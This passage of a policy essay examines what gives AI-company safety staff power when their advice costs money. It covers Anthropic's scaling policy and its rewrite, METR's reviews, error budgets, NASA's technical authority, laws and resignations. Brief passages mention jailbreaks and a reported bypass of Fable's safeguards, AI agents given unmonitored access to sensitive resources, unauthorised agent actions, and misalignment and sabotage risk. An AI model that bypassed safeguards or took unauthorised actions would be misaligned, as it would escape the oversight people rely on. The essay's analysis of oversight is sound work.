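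The difference probably had little to do with the safety researchers' past contributions to the product. In 2023 the danger was hypothetical, so there was nothing to measure and compare with a limit. By 2026 another company had been attacked, and OpenAI had a written threshold that its new model seemed close to crossing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since customers won't trust a company whose agents break into other people's computers. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI would make a large sacrifice for safety, but weaker evidence that its safety staff could have forced it to.

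OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It might tighten the rules based on what it had learned, or loosen those that had become inconvenient.

### The people who left

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) described his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson thought AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture was broken.

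Robinson's main argument concerns "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The sycophantic update offers evidence both for and against the practice. OpenAI learned about the problem from real use and began undoing the release within days, as the practice intends. But a very large number of people had already been exposed to the model, and some mistakes can't be reversed that quickly.

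OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson wanted standards like those of the nuclear industry. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) noted that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns, but a company can stop for an alarming result and still be in too much of a hurry to find less obvious ones.

Robinson's job suggests that a place in the release process may not bring much power. Astley and Zajac would expect a person whose work accompanies every major launch to be influential, but a safety report can describe a risk accurately without giving its author any right to delay the launch. A manager in a hurry may value the person who finishes such reports on time, but Robinson wanted a different kind of respect.

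People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample. Colleagues who think the company is careful enough have little reason to write about it, and those who leave may judge their old employer harshly. But in 2024 departing employees also had a strong reason not to criticise OpenAI. Kahn reported that they had to sign an agreement never to do so, or lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. Until then, former employees who criticised the company risked losing a lot of money, so the few who spoke probably meant what they said, and others may have kept quiet.

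At least five of InstructGPT's 20 authors, including one of the two team leads, had left OpenAI by August 2024. Christiano and Amanda Askell left before the paper appeared, and Leike resigned in May 2024. That August, Fortune (2024) listed John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jeff Wu among the departures. Some turnover is normal in an industry where rivals pay well for such researchers, and the five didn't all leave over safety.

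Another InstructGPT author, Sandhini Agarwal, did gain authority. By April 2025 she was leading OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and a spokesperson said that she judged which safeguards were necessary. If credit for InstructGPT helped her get that position, it helped one person's career, in a role concerned with the models OpenAI is about to release. The researchers who wanted to work on superintelligence had as much credit for InstructGPT as she did, but it didn't get them the computing power they had been promised.

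## What did making safeguards a condition of release do at Anthropic?

OpenAI didn't have to hold back any product when its Superalignment team went without the computing power it was promised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was supposed to make products wait for safety work. Under the policy, once a model could do certain dangerous things, the company needed stricter safeguards before it could continue training and releasing such models.

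### How the policy made safety worth money

Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet a higher "AI Safety Level". Level 3, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such powerful models would require.

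*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long newsletter critique by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the most important passage of the policy's 2023 version. Following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to delay their release, whenever Anthropic could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. Anthropic also wanted the policy to reward its staff for solving safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". The policy therefore combined the commercial argument for safety with a right to block scaling or release.

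Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and the safeguard it requires will take 60 days to build, or 50 with four more engineers. Because the policy delays release until the safeguard is ready, hiring those engineers would bring forward $50 million of sales, so the safety team should have no trouble hiring them. Without the policy, the company would release the model immediately and the extra engineers would only be an expense.

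But under the rule, a finding that the model has crossed the threshold also costs the company money. If the people who test the model conclude that it hasn't, the company gains $300 million without building anything. It would gain the same amount by changing the rule.

### The filters that many departments had to accept

Anthropic began applying level 3 to some of its models in May 2025. The main safeguards against misuse were classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers have to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

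Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of what the policy did inside Anthropic. In 2023 he worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies and persuade companies to adopt them. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy and later led its rewrite. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects.

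Researchers chose to work on the classifiers largely because the policy required them, but Karnofsky thinks coordination mattered as much. Engineers had to make the classifiers cheap to run and build them into the systems that serve customers. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and other priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous.

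A responsible-AI team at another company would have had to win these people over one at a time. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the classifiers and met regularly with the departments involved. Safety staff could point to a goal the company had announced and its leaders supported.

The classifiers also seem to lose Anthropic money. In an October 2026 reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei listed the company's strong biological safeguards among the steps that had been "very costly to us commercially". Meta's anti-fraud staff and Microsoft's ethics team never got their companies to accept a comparable loss as a standing requirement.

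Still, Amodei takes biological weapons seriously and might have wanted the classifiers even without the policy. Anthropic says some other companies now use similar classifiers, so this exact rule can't be the only way to get them. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received.

He is more confident about a side effect. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on its safeguards to show its board and the public that it had met level 3. Since then, when colleagues have proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, somebody has often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. A safety team can use the prospect of that embarrassment every week, but could probably threaten to stop a launch only once or twice a year.

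Making a safeguard a condition of release doesn't guarantee that it keeps working afterwards. Anthropic's classifiers were its best example of a successful release condition. In August 2026, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it hadn't noticed earlier, and it raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment was still no higher than "low".

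### What counted as secure enough

Level 3 also required better security, but the results were more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems faster. Much of the effort went into limiting how quickly data can leave the company's network, which makes it hard to steal something as large as a model's weights. He worries that this distracted from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Corporate security chiefs had the same problem with the security certificates that customers asked for.

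Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled engineer with permission to use the weights be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or working for a foreign state. Until then it had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the policy, calls this a minor revision.

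The company announced in the same month that it was applying level 3, so a safety team that wanted the stricter standard lost it just as the company would have had to meet it. Perhaps hardly any company could stop such an insider, in which case the amendment made the policy more honest.

An earlier change had happened in a similar way. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. The policy had required tests every three months, and the new version required them every six. Anthropic explained that rushing produces worse tests, which is reasonable. It said it had learned that year that it needed more flexibility and needed to track better whether it was following its own rules.

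### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Level 3 took a lot of work, but Anthropic could do it and keep selling models. The next thresholds included models that could substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction, and models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Most people understood the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its models' weights from government-backed hackers. But RAND, an American research organisation, has said that the strictest standard of this kind is "currently not possible".

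Karnofsky thought the only ways to meet these requirements in time were to stop developing AI, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. In the earlier example, four extra engineers were worth $50 million because they could finish the safeguard ten days sooner. If the safeguard will take five years and competitors carry on, four engineers make almost no difference to the company's income, and the judgement about the threshold matters far more than the engineering.

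Karnofsky writes of "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessment. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of these lines could do the company great damage, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. An employee has little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission, but Karnofsky had spent a year arguing for a new policy, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it.

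The tests left plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes. Given this uncertainty, the company adopted the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, which was to its credit, though it could afford them.

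A decision about AI research is harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of the company's most junior researchers. If it had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the danger that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was getting difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the danger even though its conclusion meant it didn't have to.

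Anthropic had practised for that obligation the previous autumn with a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly to prevent people from misusing models. The policy's requirements for models that might misbehave on their own remained mostly untested. Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one.

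### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable and reaching it would clearly do good. He compares it to running five kilometres, where someone aiming for a personal best will run faster than someone aiming for the world record. On this view, the classifiers succeeded because people could see how to build them, while the requirements for later levels were so daunting that they produced little except worry.

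The evidence for this is three or four goals at one company, and Karnofsky sorted them into achievable and unachievable after seeing how they turned out. The goals also differed in how much they interfered with releases. Anthropic could build the classifiers and keep releasing models, whereas the later requirements might have stopped it for years. Anthropic could have stopped, so in that sense the later requirements were achievable too. They were unachievable because Anthropic wasn't willing to stop for that long.

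So the principle lets business costs influence which safeguards the company requires of itself. Karnofsky openly wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He thinks that demanding expensive measures for a modest benefit turns people against safety and tempts staff to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. When Anthropic drew up its newer goals, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought the goals were feasible.

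His reasoning fits Redwood Research's case of limited political will. A company that writes its own rules can always rewrite those that demand more than it is willing to do. If Anthropic was never going to stop for years, requiring it to do so protected nobody and made its risk assessments less trustworthy in the meantime.

But what counts as achievable depends on the market as well as on engineering. Suppose Anthropic can tolerate a two-month delay while its nearest competitor is six months behind. If the gap shrinks to three weeks, managers may sincerely call the same delay unachievable, although the model is just as dangerous. Unlike a threshold based on harm, a goal based on feasibility would change with the gap, and each new version of the goal could be a little easier to meet than the last without anybody deciding to care less about safety.

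### Version 3.0

Anthropic published its rewritten policy on 24 February 2026. Sophie Williams and Freund compared it with the old one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause, with an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |
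| Level 3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Protecting weights from government-backed hackers | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for reducing risk | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals that aren't binding |
| Public account of the risks | Reports on particular models and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |

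Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said nobody would benefit if Anthropic gave up training models. The company did promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

The new policy strengthened some kinds of leverage for Anthropic's safety staff and weakened another. Most employees may now read the unredacted risk reports, and in March the company published expanded arrangements for reporting suspected breaches without retaliation. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors are already creating similar risks, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. But the policy no longer says that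 the company will stop, so safety researchers can't cite that commitment.

Karnofsky thinks the loss is smaller than it looks. In his experience, the old policy never made people drop everything else for safety. He says it influenced people mostly because they knew the company had announced a goal and its leaders would be annoyed to miss it. He argues that a roadmap keeps that pressure and sets more specific goals. Mowshowitz replies that fear of embarrassment is much weaker than fear of having to stop. He expects Anthropic to invest too little in precautions if it doesn't fear having to stop.

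The roadmap has produced some results. One goal was for an internal system to find jailbreaks of the biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them. The company had only "moderate confidence" of achieving this by January 2027, but it did so in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. By April it had also completed an internal report on how keeping users' data for longer could improve its safeguards. That report may have contributed to the 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 in June.

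However, Anthropic chose these goals and judged for itself whether it had met them. It completed another goal, to "launch" ambitious security projects, by starting them. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these goals required the company to hold back a model that was ready to sell.

Anthropic did hold back its Mythos-level models that spring, and Amodei lists the delay among the company's costly decisions. The February rewrite of the company's policy had removed its references to hacking, so the largest known delay of the year concerned a danger that the policy no longer mentioned. Leaders who are worried enough can evidently impose a release condition without a standing rule, but safety staff can't do so when their leaders are less worried than they are.

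### Was it a promise?

Many people thought Anthropic had already committed to pausing. In a 2023 discussion, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that only somebody who hadn't read the policy could miss them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens.

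The condition was not absolute, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. According to Williams and Freund, the first version also let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any developer about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

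Habryka and Mowshowitz complain that people relied on the rule, but they don't argue that Anthropic should have kept it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter laws.

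Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment and that he and others had shown poor judgement in making it sound ironclad. He still considers the new version a substantial improvement.

This affects safety staff as well as the company's reputation. Mayer and colleagues' research on moral appeals suggests that quoting the company's public promises is one of the better ways to persuade a manager. If everybody knows that Anthropic revised its most famous promise when keeping it became expensive, a manager can answer that the promise being quoted can be revised too. Recruits who joined because of the old policy may also trust the next one less.

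Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. They thought that if it had kept the rule and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little to the danger, even when this was false. They preferred an open admission, though they worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies since 2023, would use it as an excuse.

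They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Either would have given safety staff a firmer commitment to rely on than a public target.

In response to the general complaint, Karnofsky says that nobody knows enough to write good binding rules years ahead. He thinks Anthropic might be right to pause alone in some future crisis, but he expects that in current politics a lone pause would make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money. One commenter replied that the political climate depends partly on what AI companies say, so Anthropic should have been campaigning for a pause instead of treating the climate as fixed. Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down and proposed legislation.

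Karnofsky is persuasive about a pause that might last for years, but less so about shorter ones. Anthropic withheld Mythos-level models from the public for a couple of months and survived commercially. The company could have kept a binding rule that delayed release for a limited time, for example up to three months, while staff finished a safeguard. Such a rule would have been achievable in his sense and would have preserved some of the right to block release.

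### Letting outsiders check

Without a promised pause, much depends on whether the risk reports are accurate. Anthropic writes them itself, and the policy requires outside review only for extremely capable models or in other limited circumstances. The company has arranged several reviews earlier than it had to. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

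METR has done most of this work. It helped to invent policies of this kind, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it has been critical. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

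The August report ran to 186 pages and was franker than most companies' accounts of their own failings. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several of its admissions, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions in important settings from "very low" to "low". The report's frankness is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest once a bad result no longer threatened to shut it down.

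In October, METR assessed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards and alignment training. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Material that Anthropic had removed from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

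That assessment is uncomfortable for a company racing to make its models more capable. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable release reduces the safety margin, and the safety team's work will have to make up the difference.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions. Later, in mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and it could not veto their published analysis of the risks, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026).

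METR then examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its previous filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based its decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

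This is the kind of declaration that Karnofsky had said the old policy discouraged. The threshold closely resembles the old one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, and he thought reaching that one would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold mainly committed the company to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap. That weaker obligation may have made Anthropic more willing to make the declaration. But the company was also about to sell shares, and hiding a known risk from investors can lead to lawsuits. It had also reworded the threshold since February, so the old and new ones aren't exactly the same.

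Outsiders can't easily check the declaration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers' work, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. The first reason was commercial and the second was about safety, and the committee couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have released the evidence if only one had applied.

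## What gives a safety team power when its advice costs money?

Anthropic could refuse the British committee because it had let reviewers in voluntarily and on its own terms. A safety team that relies on its leaders' goodwill is in much the same position. It can ask them for something costly, but it has no recourse if they refuse.

Companies and governments have tried at least four ways of giving safety staff power when their advice costs money. If, for example, a safety team wants to delay a launch by 30 days and the product would earn $5 million a day, following the team's advice would cost $150 million.

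| Source of power | When the company accepts the delay |
|---|---|
| A stop rule agreed in advance | The number of failures has passed a limit |
| An independent authority | An official who doesn't answer for the launch date refuses to sign |
| The law | The expected penalty for launching early is more than $150 million |
| Staff who speak out or leave | Losing them would cost more than $150 million |

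Under a stop rule or an independent authority, nobody has to show that a delay pays for itself. Laws and staff departures, like the commercial argument, still influence the company through its finances. But legislators can base a penalty on the harm to outsiders, whether or not customers care about it.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

Google's reliability engineers want its online services to stay up, while its developers want to keep changing them. Changes cause about 70% of outages, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Google manages the conflict with an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have before its developers must stop releasing new features.

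A target of 99.9% availability allows a service to fail 0.1% of the time, a budget of 43.2 minutes every 30 days. Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes on day 5, and another takes it down for 20 minutes on day 12. The total is now 45 minutes, 1.8 over budget. If the company always counts the previous 30 days, the total stays over budget until day 35, when the first outage drops out, and developers lose 23 days of releases.

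Thurgood's policy uses a four-week window but works the same way. Once a service has exceeded its error budget, developers may release only security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. The reliability engineers don't have to justify the freeze, because managers agreed to it when they approved the policy. Developers also have a reason to prevent outages, since a freeze stops them from shipping. In return, if the service has failed for only ten minutes that month, nobody can hold up a release just because it might cause another five.

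The policy still leaves room for judgement. Anyone who disputes the calculation can take the matter to the chief technology officer, who may also want the new features. Google Cloud describes a more lenient version, in which one outage uses up 70% of a 30-day budget and ordinary errors push the total over the limit. If the reliability engineers think that kind of failure is rare or has been adequately dealt with, they can treat the service as back on target. Google Cloud says the policy "errs on the side of development velocity", but the engineers make the decision themselves, so they can grant it as a favour.

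Thurgood wrote the policy as a template for an imaginary game service, so it shows what Google's engineers recommend but not how often anyone has had to stop. Outages are also unusually easy to write a rule about, because customers notice them. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the software company's customer contracts include its availability target. Managers therefore have a commercial reason to accept the limit, which they might not have for harm that no customer sees.

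An AI company could apply a similar rule to its agents. If it tolerated one serious unauthorised action per 100,000 sessions, and customers ran 2 million sessions a week, it would stop releasing new versions when its staff counted more than 20 such actions in a week. But if the safety team built a better detector and found 26 where it used to find 13, releases would stop even though the agents were no more dangerous than before, and managers would soon become ambivalent about better detectors.

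The rule also wouldn't help with rare disasters. A company can tolerate 43 minutes of service failure and learn from it, but if a model would cause a catastrophe once in ten years, the count stays at zero until it happens. For that kind of risk, somebody has to be able to stop a launch based on a judgement.

### An authority that doesn't answer for the schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the shuttle programme, whose work they were supposed to check.

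The Board wanted to separate the people who judged the risk from the people who had to launch on time. Programme managers would keep control of the schedule and budget. A new technical authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide when to waive them. The authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost", according to the report as quoted by Spaceflight Now. The Board also recommended independent funding for NASA's safety office.

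The technical authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Managers had grown used to foam hitting the shuttle and treated it as a maintenance problem. The Board wanted people who gained nothing from an early launch to make such decisions. At Microsoft, the staff who decided what counted as a security flaw were able to exclude Andrew Harris's discovery.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority and set up a separately funded centre where engineers could investigate difficult problems. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would mean rushing later flights. Discovery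 flew in July and landed safely.

Griffin may have been right, though one safe landing is little evidence either way. Scolese and O'Connor could object openly, but the final decision wasn't theirs. They were protected after they lost the argument. O'Connor kept his job, and Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year. Few of the safety staff who lost arguments at technology companies did as well.

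Independence also has drawbacks. An official with no responsibility for the schedule has little reason to care whether a delay is worthwhile, and can always find one more thing to check. A separate authority can also add procedures without much thought. The Board criticised shuttle managers who "deferred to layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety".

Companies would find NASA's arrangement hard to copy because the chief executive usually controls every budget. The nearest equivalents at AI companies are bodies such as OpenAI's safety panel and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board could guarantee such a body enough money for several years, so that managers couldn't cut its budget to punish an unwelcome decision.

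NASA also had to answer to politicians who were not selling anything. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the agenda for NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, and the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, included both schedule pressure and the technical authority. An AI company faces such questioning only if a government requires it.

### Laws that a safety team can cite

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives safety staff leverage. The largest AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act protects employees who work on those risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and inform directors of those concerns at least once a quarter.

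The law penalizes a company for violating its own framework, but the company writes that framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of the three laws sets a specific level of danger at which a company must hold back a launch.

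California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, far less than the $150 million that a 30-day delay costs. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, that is $1.8 billion, so avoiding even a 10% chance of the fine would be worth $180 million. A safety team could use that figure to win the delay, provided that launching early would break the law.

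The US government intervened much more directly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

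David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but the facts were unclear.

The episode gave safety staff everywhere a new commercial argument. At an invented rate of $5 million a day, 19 days off the market would cost $95 million, so a safeguard that made such an order less likely could pay for itself. OpenAI soon had reason to take the government seriously too, because on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration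 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A safety team can make little use of a rule that nobody will explain. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considered the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing because companies could hardly dispute a decision.

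Anthropic also had reason to suspect that the order was politically motivated. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. If executives think that officials punish companies they dislike, they may spend money on lobbyists instead of safeguards. The order could also have hindered safety work directly. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

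Days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators placed inside companies, limit AI systems improving themselves, and control the general pace of development. One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This would guarantee safety staff time for tests, and Anthropic couldn't remove it by rewriting a policy, as it can with its own release conditions.

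Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

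The objection has some force. A large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and if everybody has to slow down, the leader may keep its lead. But a compulsory wait would also burden Anthropic, because the first company to build the stronger model has to start waiting first. Congress could require the wait without letting Anthropic draft the details, but it hasn't done so, so a safety team can't rely on it yet.

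### Speaking up or leaving

Safety staff can also put pressure on a company themselves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. The possibility of exit makes voice more effective, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. But the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

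Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, ten of whom would refuse to approve a dangerous launch. If those ten resign, the company still has 90% of its safety staff, but nobody who would refuse. Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't free people from the public harm it causes. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with what it builds.

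When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he soon did. This is the clearest example of employees at an AI company gaining power by threatening to quit, though the dispute wasn't over a safety measure. There were enough of them to ruin the company by leaving, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if it collapsed. A safety team is seldom large enough to pose that threat, and its members seldom have a financial reason to make it.

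Employees spoke out on a large scale in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 1,200 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. When it appeared, it had 1,134 signatories, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

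Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed the letter, so it is hard to call it a revolt. The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, not an immediate slowdown, and made no demands of their employers. The executives' support helped the letter politically but makes it poor evidence that employees can force a company to accept a cost. Their support also made it easier for other staff to say publicly that the race was dangerous, because their bosses had just said so.

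Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on a safety team, so Anthropic lost someone who was helping it move faster.

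Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo.

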